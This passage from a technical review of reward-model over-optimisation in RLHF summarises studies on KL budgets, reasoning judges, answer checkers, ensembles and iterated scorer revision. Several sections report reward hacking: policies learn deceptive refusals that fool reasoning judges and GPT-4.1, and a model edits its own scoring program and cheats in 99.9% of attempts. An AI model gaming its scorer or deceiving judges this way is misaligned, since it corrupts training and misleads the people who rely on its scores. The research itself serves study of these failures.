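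Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score that policies reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other.

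Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs instead, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for response length changed the curves but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

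An example from Gao and colleagues shows how little a gold score guarantees about a single answer. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter reward model.

| Best of | Answer | Training score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

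The small reward model scored "tornado" above the right answer. The gold scorer ranked those two correctly, but it also scored "pothole" above "sponge". The formulas describe averages over many prompts, which are much smoother than these single comparisons. Even so, the curves measure agreement with another reward model, and Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out any mismatch between that model and what people want.

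### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule connecting the amount of preference data to the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each prompt makes a fraction *p* of all possible responses relevant. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

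$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This combines two upper limits on the gain, and the lower one applies. The first depends on drift: a policy that has moved *K* nats from a base policy with no information about quality can gain at most σ√(2*K*). The second depends on the data. Each comparison involves two responses, so *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. Any other response is a guess, with average expected quality. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2*pM* responses, which lies at most about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)) above the mean if quality is normally distributed.

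More drift therefore can't improve quality once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*). The largest useful *K* grows only with the logarithm of the data, so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies about 2.3 extra nats. The gain grows even more slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as training scorers. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the peak gold score that selection could reach. With the smallest scorer and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. When the team added realistic noise to the smallest scorer's labels, log *M* fitted slightly better than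 √(log *M*). The evidence that the peak grows very slowly is strong, but the exact form of the growth is less certain.

The rule is also not guaranteed to hold for reinforcement learning as teams practise it. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal trained policy, but ran no reinforcement learning. Their theory also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. The scorer in their proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising harder against such a scorer wastes drift without lowering the average quality. Real reward models do worse because they make confident mistakes about responses about which the data provides little information.

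### A judge that is fooled along with the training scorer

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might no longer hold once policies could actively manipulate a scorer, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Liu and colleagues used a similar design with newer models in their study of reasoning judges, and their policies did learn to manipulate the scorer.

The gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train the Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and were then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for matching the scores. The researchers limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of their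 cost.

The team then trained three policies against the judges, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and used gpt-oss-120b to score their responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The results with the non-reasoning judges resembled the 2022 curves. Most of the policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then dropped steeply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the drop, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the drop.

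Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from their training judges, but this time gpt-oss-120b gave them high scores too. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By the standard of the earlier experiments, almost the whole gain survived the change of scorer.

The researchers also varied how they built the judges. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

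| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Never reached a high level |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Never reached a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Ended very high |
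| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Ended very high |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed responses predicted training results poorly. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than either of the successful judges did, but its policies still failed. Reasoning judges that had not imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did no better in training than the non-reasoning ones. A judge that had learned from reasoning averaging 43 tokens (word fragments) instead of 982 led to more severe failures, and a 1.7B reasoning judge slowed the decline without stopping it.

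These high scores came from the deceptive refusals that the researchers found when reading the responses. All 100 responses they inspected from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge used this strategy. After a pilot study, they had already added a rule against such tricks to the judge's prompt. When they rewrote the prompt to target this specific trick, gpt-oss-120b still gave such responses high scores.

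The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The Arena-Hard benchmark compares two responses instead of scoring each one, and it uses different prompts. The Llama policy's creative-writing score on it was slightly above those of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, which were much stronger models, but the policy scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also learned to deceive the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. The two Qwen policies trained against the scoring judges did less well on Arena-Hard, so the deception doesn't always transfer to this benchmark.

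A gain can therefore survive a new scorer, new prompts and a new way of grading and still be false, which is an extreme case of correlated errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning made the smaller judges more effective. But imitation may also have copied the gold judge's blind spots, so that any policy able to fool the copy could fool the original. This would explain why the judges without imitation led to gains that gpt-oss-120b rejected, but not GPT-4.1's verdicts, which suggest that language-model judges in general share some weaknesses. For the same reason, averaging several reward models or judges helps only if their errors differ.

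### Answer checkers and tests

Developers like to use a program that compares a final answer with an answer key as a scorer, partly because persuasive wording doesn't affect the score. The program still makes mistakes, and a policy can benefit from some of them. The survey by Gupta and Joshi sorts these mistakes into wrong rejections, where a correct answer earns nothing, and wrong acceptances, where an incorrect answer earns the reward.

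Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Language models used as checkers tend to accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

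Tests for computer programs also tend to accept incorrect programs, because they try only a few inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another audit, an automated attacker searched for wrong fixes to real software bugs that would still pass the official tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But whether tests err in this direction depends on who wrote them. In one set written by a language model, 62% of the tests rejected the correct fix.

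*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines the two error rates in a single number, *J*, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the checker that randomly misjudges 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.6, the factor that scales the true score. As long as *J* is positive, random errors only slow learning. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues confirmed the boundary at zero in experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise.

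Wrong acceptances do more harm in practice than wrong rejections, although *J* treats them as equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi report two noisy runs from the same programming experiments, both with a *J* of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 under a clean checker.

The difference is much greater when a policy can learn to trigger the error, as in the arithmetic experiments with trigger words. Wrong rejections still lower performance. In one study, a policy trained with a rule-based checker averaged 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances can ruin a policy. In one run against a language-model judge, 94% of outputs shrank to the same stock opening phrase. In another study, with a judge that answered only yes or no, 5 of 10 repeated runs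 on mathematics problems collapsed, and most of those policies ended up submitting nothing.

Some wrong acceptances are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the naturally weak tests of a programming dataset. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests raised training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The inflated part of the reward disappeared when the scorer changed, and the weak tests did not make the policy worse. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three model families, probably because the policies found no general way to get bad programs accepted. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in certain tasks, so an average over the whole dataset would hide the problem.

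Some researchers recommend choosing a checker that avoids wrong acceptances above all, while Rad and colleagues' analysis favours the one with the highest *J*. Gupta and Joshi leave the question open. The case for avoiding wrong acceptances is strongest when a policy could learn to produce them at will. An error rate measured before training doesn't show whether the policy could do this.

Checkers are least affected by this problem when answers are short and have a standard form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with a rule-based checker to training with a language model as the checker. The choice made little difference when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were more complex mathematical objects, which rules have trouble matching. Developers therefore have a reason to replace rules with a language model for harder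 subjects, which brings back the weaknesses of judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that language-model checkers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but easier for a policy to exploit. In one run with a checker the researchers had fine-tuned, the training reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. Checkers that output a verdict directly, without generating text, were much harder to exploit.

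Even a strict program can test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models were supposed to work out a general rule, but the program checked only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule. Other experiments let the model edit the program that scored it. In the worst case, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

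A gain measured by a checker can also survive a change of scorer and still be misleading. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the update rule amplified habits the model already had, and another is that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for under 4%. Whatever the cause, most of the Qwen model's gain did not depend on the scorer being right. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

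## Do equally accurate scorers produce the same model?

Two equally accurate scorers can train different models because they can be wrong about different responses. In some experiments, the resulting models still get nearly the same benchmark scores, and a few base models improve even when the rewards are random.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built sets of reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each run used a different seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same reward data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: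 summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without factual errors.

The 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Those with 3 billion parameters matched human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time on average (standard deviation 0.8 points). For assistant replies, the average was 69.2% (standard deviation 0.6 points). Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the scorers make the same mistakes. Two scorers that each get 71 of 100 pairs right could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 58.

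Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, models with different pretraining seeds made the same choice only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on model size. Models that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time.

The disagreements also affected the measured gains. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with a different one. The different-seed share was also 76% for the best of two summaries, and correlated normal errors would produce a constant share like this. Among the smallest models, the different-seed share was 80%, so larger reward models didn't close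 the gap.

The reward models agreed less about the summaries as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps of training on the Reddit task, the team sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The data rule out most models but leave many, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the procedure returns. They found underspecification in image recognition, language processing and several medical applications by changing the seed and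 testing the resulting models on unusual inputs.

Underspecified models fail in different ways even when their training is identical apart from the seed. Misleading training data, by contrast, tend to cause the same failure in every model trained on them. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and another classifier trained on the same images would probably have learned to do the same. Averaging several scorers helps only where their errors differ, so it can reduce errors from underspecification but is unlikely to remove those caused by misleading data that the scorers share.

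### Training against five reward models at once

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by combining five reward models into an ensemble, usually by taking the mean or median of their scores. Some ensembles used models with different pretraining seeds, and others used models that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds. Each model's zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt, which would make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. The team therefore added a small training penalty that pushed the two scores in each pair of responses to sum to zero.

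Both kinds of ensemble improved best-of-64 selection on the Reddit task. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the policy's ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds.

The results were more mixed in reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the larger model's average score for policies trained on the Reddit task. The first number is for a KL weight of 0.03 and the second is for 0.01, which lets the policy drift further. The ensembles average their members' scores.

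| Size of each reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46, −1.78 | −0.46, −1.31 | −0.34, −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51, 1.43 | 1.66, 1.56 | 1.85, 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59, 1.73 | 2.09, 2.36 | 2.00, 2.37 |

At the middle size, further drift helped only the policy trained against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. At the smallest size it hurt every policy, and at the largest the two ensembles gave almost equal results. The larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the others and could share their errors, so the team also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare responses. The ensembles did better in these comparisons too, but there were more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse.

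Some faults persisted with every ensemble because all the members rewarded them. On the assistant task, about half of the responses became lists after training with the ensemble, and the same happened with three of its five members individually. Lists made up only about 8% of the preference data and were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble give usefully different scores to borderline responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from their training data.

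Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles in another 2023 study, but they used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, an alternative that takes less compute because it averages the weights of several reward models into one. The models it combines share a pretraining run, so it doesn't add the diversity that helped most in the Google experiments.

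These reward models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But shared errors remain a problem in newer judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine leading language-model judges is only about as informative as two independent judges. This would happen if the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of about 0.44.

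### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

Accuracy measures how often a scorer ranks two responses correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this distance affects how fast a policy learns. They define the reward variance for a prompt as

$$V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

where *y* and *y′* are two responses sampled independently from the policy. The variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the scorer.

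Razin and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a given amount. The minimum is proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the variance of the scores the starting policy's responses get, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the training score. If the policy's likely responses all get about the same score, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, almost vanishes, and the paper shows that it can't grow back quickly.

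A scorer that ranks every response correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Training can be faster with a scorer that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

The best scorer also depends on the starting policy. Suppose answers G and H are equally good. Scorer G gives 1 to answer G and 0 to everything else, and scorer H does the same for answer H. If a policy produces G in a fifth of its responses and H once in a million, the variance of its reward is 0.16 under scorer G and about 0.000001 under scorer H. It would learn quickly from scorer G and hardly at all from scorer H. If the two frequencies were swapped, the policy would learn quickly from scorer H instead.

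The proofs about accuracy and different starting policies use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. All the theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would undo any uniform compression of the scores.

To test the theory, the team treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and varied how many of the compared responses came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to create a scorer that ranked every response correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. All seven scorers used a common scale, and the table shows five of them.

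| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The team trained the policy against each scorer for six passes through the prompts. The compressed scorer raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes, an imperfect reward model could raise true quality faster than ArmoRM, but the advantage didn't last. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, since the compressed scorer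 had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and the team compared only a few scorers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

In another experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies against four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training, but they were too inaccurate for true quality to rise with them. To improve a policy, a scorer therefore has to separate the policy's responses and rank them roughly correctly.

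### The format of a judge's verdict

A team can change how finely a judge separates responses without replacing the judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions and varied how the judge gave its verdicts. Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b were the judges during training, while gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies on two benchmarks per subject.

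In one comparison, the judge either marked each rubric criterion as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied scores in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Razin and colleagues' theory allows for a less accurate scorer to produce a better policy. With the weaker judge, ratings led to a better policy in only three of eight comparisons, so a finer scale may help only if the judge can use it reliably.

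Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of the judge's output. Judges that gave a verdict and then explained it led to the best policies in 12 of 16 settings, ahead of judges that explained first and judges that gave no explanation. They suggest that a mistaken explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. This can't explain the advantage over judges that gave no explanation, because neither kind of judge writes an explanation before its verdict. That difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Many of the gaps in this study are small, such as 0.261 against 0.269 on HealthBench, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.003.

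Marking the whole rubric in one call took less compute than marking each criterion separately, but it led to a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, particularly towards criteria in the first part of the rubric. The order of the criteria is therefore another part of the scorer version that can affect the policy.

### Do scorer benchmarks predict training results?

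Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of nearly 1,900 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They then tested how well a reward model's score predicted its usefulness.

The benchmark score predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. The team had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's average result on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for best-of-n, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

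The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The team trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor results. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the model to about the level of the directly trained version, provided they suited the model being trained.

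The exceptions were reward models that started from a different model than the policy did. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 base model but were then trained differently. Reward models that started from Llama Instruct often scored higher on the benchmark, yet many failed to improve the Tulu policy. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

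The plateau among well-matched reward models suggests that the choice between two decent scorers often matters little. But the team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. Two policies with the same average score can also write very differently, since most of these tests measure correctness, not style.

### When swapping the judge makes little difference

*QUBRIC* provides the most direct evidence that judges can be interchangeable. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the same questions and rubrics, changing only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the finished policies.

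| Training judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training with each judge improved the policy on all three tests, and the final policies scored within two points of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't favour the policy trained with it. The smallest judge did as well as the others. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so gaps of about a point don't establish a ranking.

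The judges were interchangeable even though they made different mistakes. On 100 separate rubric verdicts, Qwen3-235B agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, wrongly accepting 16 responses and wrongly rejecting one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 81% of the time, wrongly accepting one and wrongly rejecting 18. GRPO cancels any leniency that applies equally to all responses to a prompt, so much of the difference between these two judges may have been harmless.

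The rubrics probably helped too. The researchers tried to state the required content in each criterion. One criterion, for example, is that the response explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A judge can check that by reading the response, but would need to know the science to check for "a scientifically accurate explanation". Agreement between judges (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) averaged 0.72 on criteria that stated the required content and 0.61 on those that relied on the judge's knowledge, though there were only 59 of the latter.

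In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, each judge used the rubric to give one overall rating, and the best of the five judges produced about twice the gain of the worst. This suggests that specific criteria limit the judge's influence, but the two studies also used different policies and questions, which could explain the difference.

### Gains from random rewards

If a judge's accuracy hardly affects the result, the policy may be learning little from the judge. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an extreme case in which both accurate and random rewards substantially raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8 points.

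They attribute this to habits the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while it reasons, even though it can't run the code, and its answers with code are more often correct. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the mechanism is clipping in GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before clipping stops it. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its rise. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping can shift the result towards whatever the model already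 tends to write.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen, which again didn't extend to Llama, but attributed much of them to an artificially low starting score. The official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, lowered the untrained model's score, and training mostly restored the score the model could already reach without the template.

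The model had also probably seen the test. Given only the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it could fill in the rest for many of them, and it answered 53.6% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it answered 2% correctly. The team then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach a new skill. But long calculations with decimal answers are quite unlike MATH-500 problems, so the experiment doesn't establish that memorisation caused all of the original gain.

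Later studies point to more than one cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports memorisation as an explanation, but it assumes that questions were leaked if the model gets them right only after training, which partly assumes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident in its usual answers, but that confidence alone wasn't enough to improve accuracy. They also offer a theoretical model of how random rewards could help even without contaminated test data.

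*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) looked beyond the test data by training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The study's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Whether a useless scorer appears to work therefore depends on the starting model and the prompts, which differ between studies that otherwise use the same method.

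### What separates the two groups of results

The length and strength of training probably explain part of the disagreement. *QUBRIC* lists 60 training steps for its instruction-following runs. In the planted-bias experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, no exploitation began before step 68. The two set-ups are too different to compare step counts directly, but short runs give a policy less time to find the errors on which judges differ. The T5 reward models also disagreed more as the policy moved further from its starting point.

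Many different scorers can produce the same improvement if training mainly brings out an ability the base model already has. The scorer matters more when the policy must learn which of several unfamiliar responses is better, or when responses differ in ways the scorer rewards but the task doesn't require, such as length.

The studies also differ in what they measure, and two scorers can seem to produce much the same model if researchers compare only average scores. *QUBRIC*'s comparison of judges reports similar benchmark scores, even though the policy trained against the Claude judge hit the length limit more often. In a separate *QUBRIC* experiment with a shopping assistant, one policy trained on rubrics written for each question, and another trained on those rubrics plus five general rules against faults such as inventing products. Their average helpfulness scores were close, at 69.7 and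 68.8, but the first policy gave invented product identifiers at a rate of 29.5% and repeated recommendations at a rate of 13.2%, compared with 7.7% and 1.6% for the second.

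## What happens when the scorer is revised between rounds of training?

Retraining a scorer on the policy's latest responses usually reduces over-optimisation. But the benefit shrinks after a few rounds, and a better scorer often fails to repair a policy that has already learned an earlier scorer's errors.

Developers revise scorers because training changes the text the scorer must judge. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between the base policy's responses, but by the end of training it rates responses unlike any in its data. In Wahi's five-output model, training against scorer A with β = 0.05 raises the share of overrated outputs from 4% to about 80%. Labeling the trained policy's responses would therefore quickly expose errors that an earlier audit could miss.

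*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the base policy's responses. When a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that best fits the responses in its data. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy without new labels, whereas most developers who revise a reward model collect new ones.

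### The loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace this approach to the Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues, whose reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses because they had seen few of them. One round has five steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts.
2. People, or a trusted scorer standing in for them, choose the better response in each pair.
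3. The developers train a new reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
4. They decide whether to train the policy against the new reward model alone or to combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose the policy's starting weights and run reinforcement learning.

The next round begins with responses from the resulting policy.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop on AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the gold scorer. In each of four rounds, the team collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

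The first round followed the familiar over-optimisation curve, with the gold score falling below zero once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from the base. After four rounds with restarts from the base policy, the gold score stayed positive even at that distance. The training and gold scores moved closer together each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever options the team chose.

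Keeping every comparison from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats of drift. The fourth reward model then learns from four times as much data as the first, so training takes more compute each round. A fixed-size sample drawn equally from all the rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, but not as well as the full set. The sample has the same mixture of old and new comparisons as the full set, so the full set's advantage probably comes mainly from its size.

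The team also combined the reward models themselves, by averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, or averaging the models' weights into one. With 70 million parameters, these combinations did about as well as the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked much better, and by the fourth round they approached the results from keeping all the data. Each of these reward models had learned from a different policy's responses, unlike the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, which shared their training data.

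Older scorers can also reduce the number of labels needed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that online training can go faster in its early stages by using the best of several imperfect scorers, without knowing beforehand which one is best.

### Measuring the distance between two scorers

Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which have a large influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of scores. They first rescale each scorer's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that two scorers differing only in their zero point and scale count as identical. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two distributions:

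$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here *a* and *a′* are two scores from the first scorer, and *b* and *b′* are two from the second. The function *k* measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two scorers have the same distribution of scores, scores from different scorers are as close on average as scores from the same scorer, and the distance is zero.

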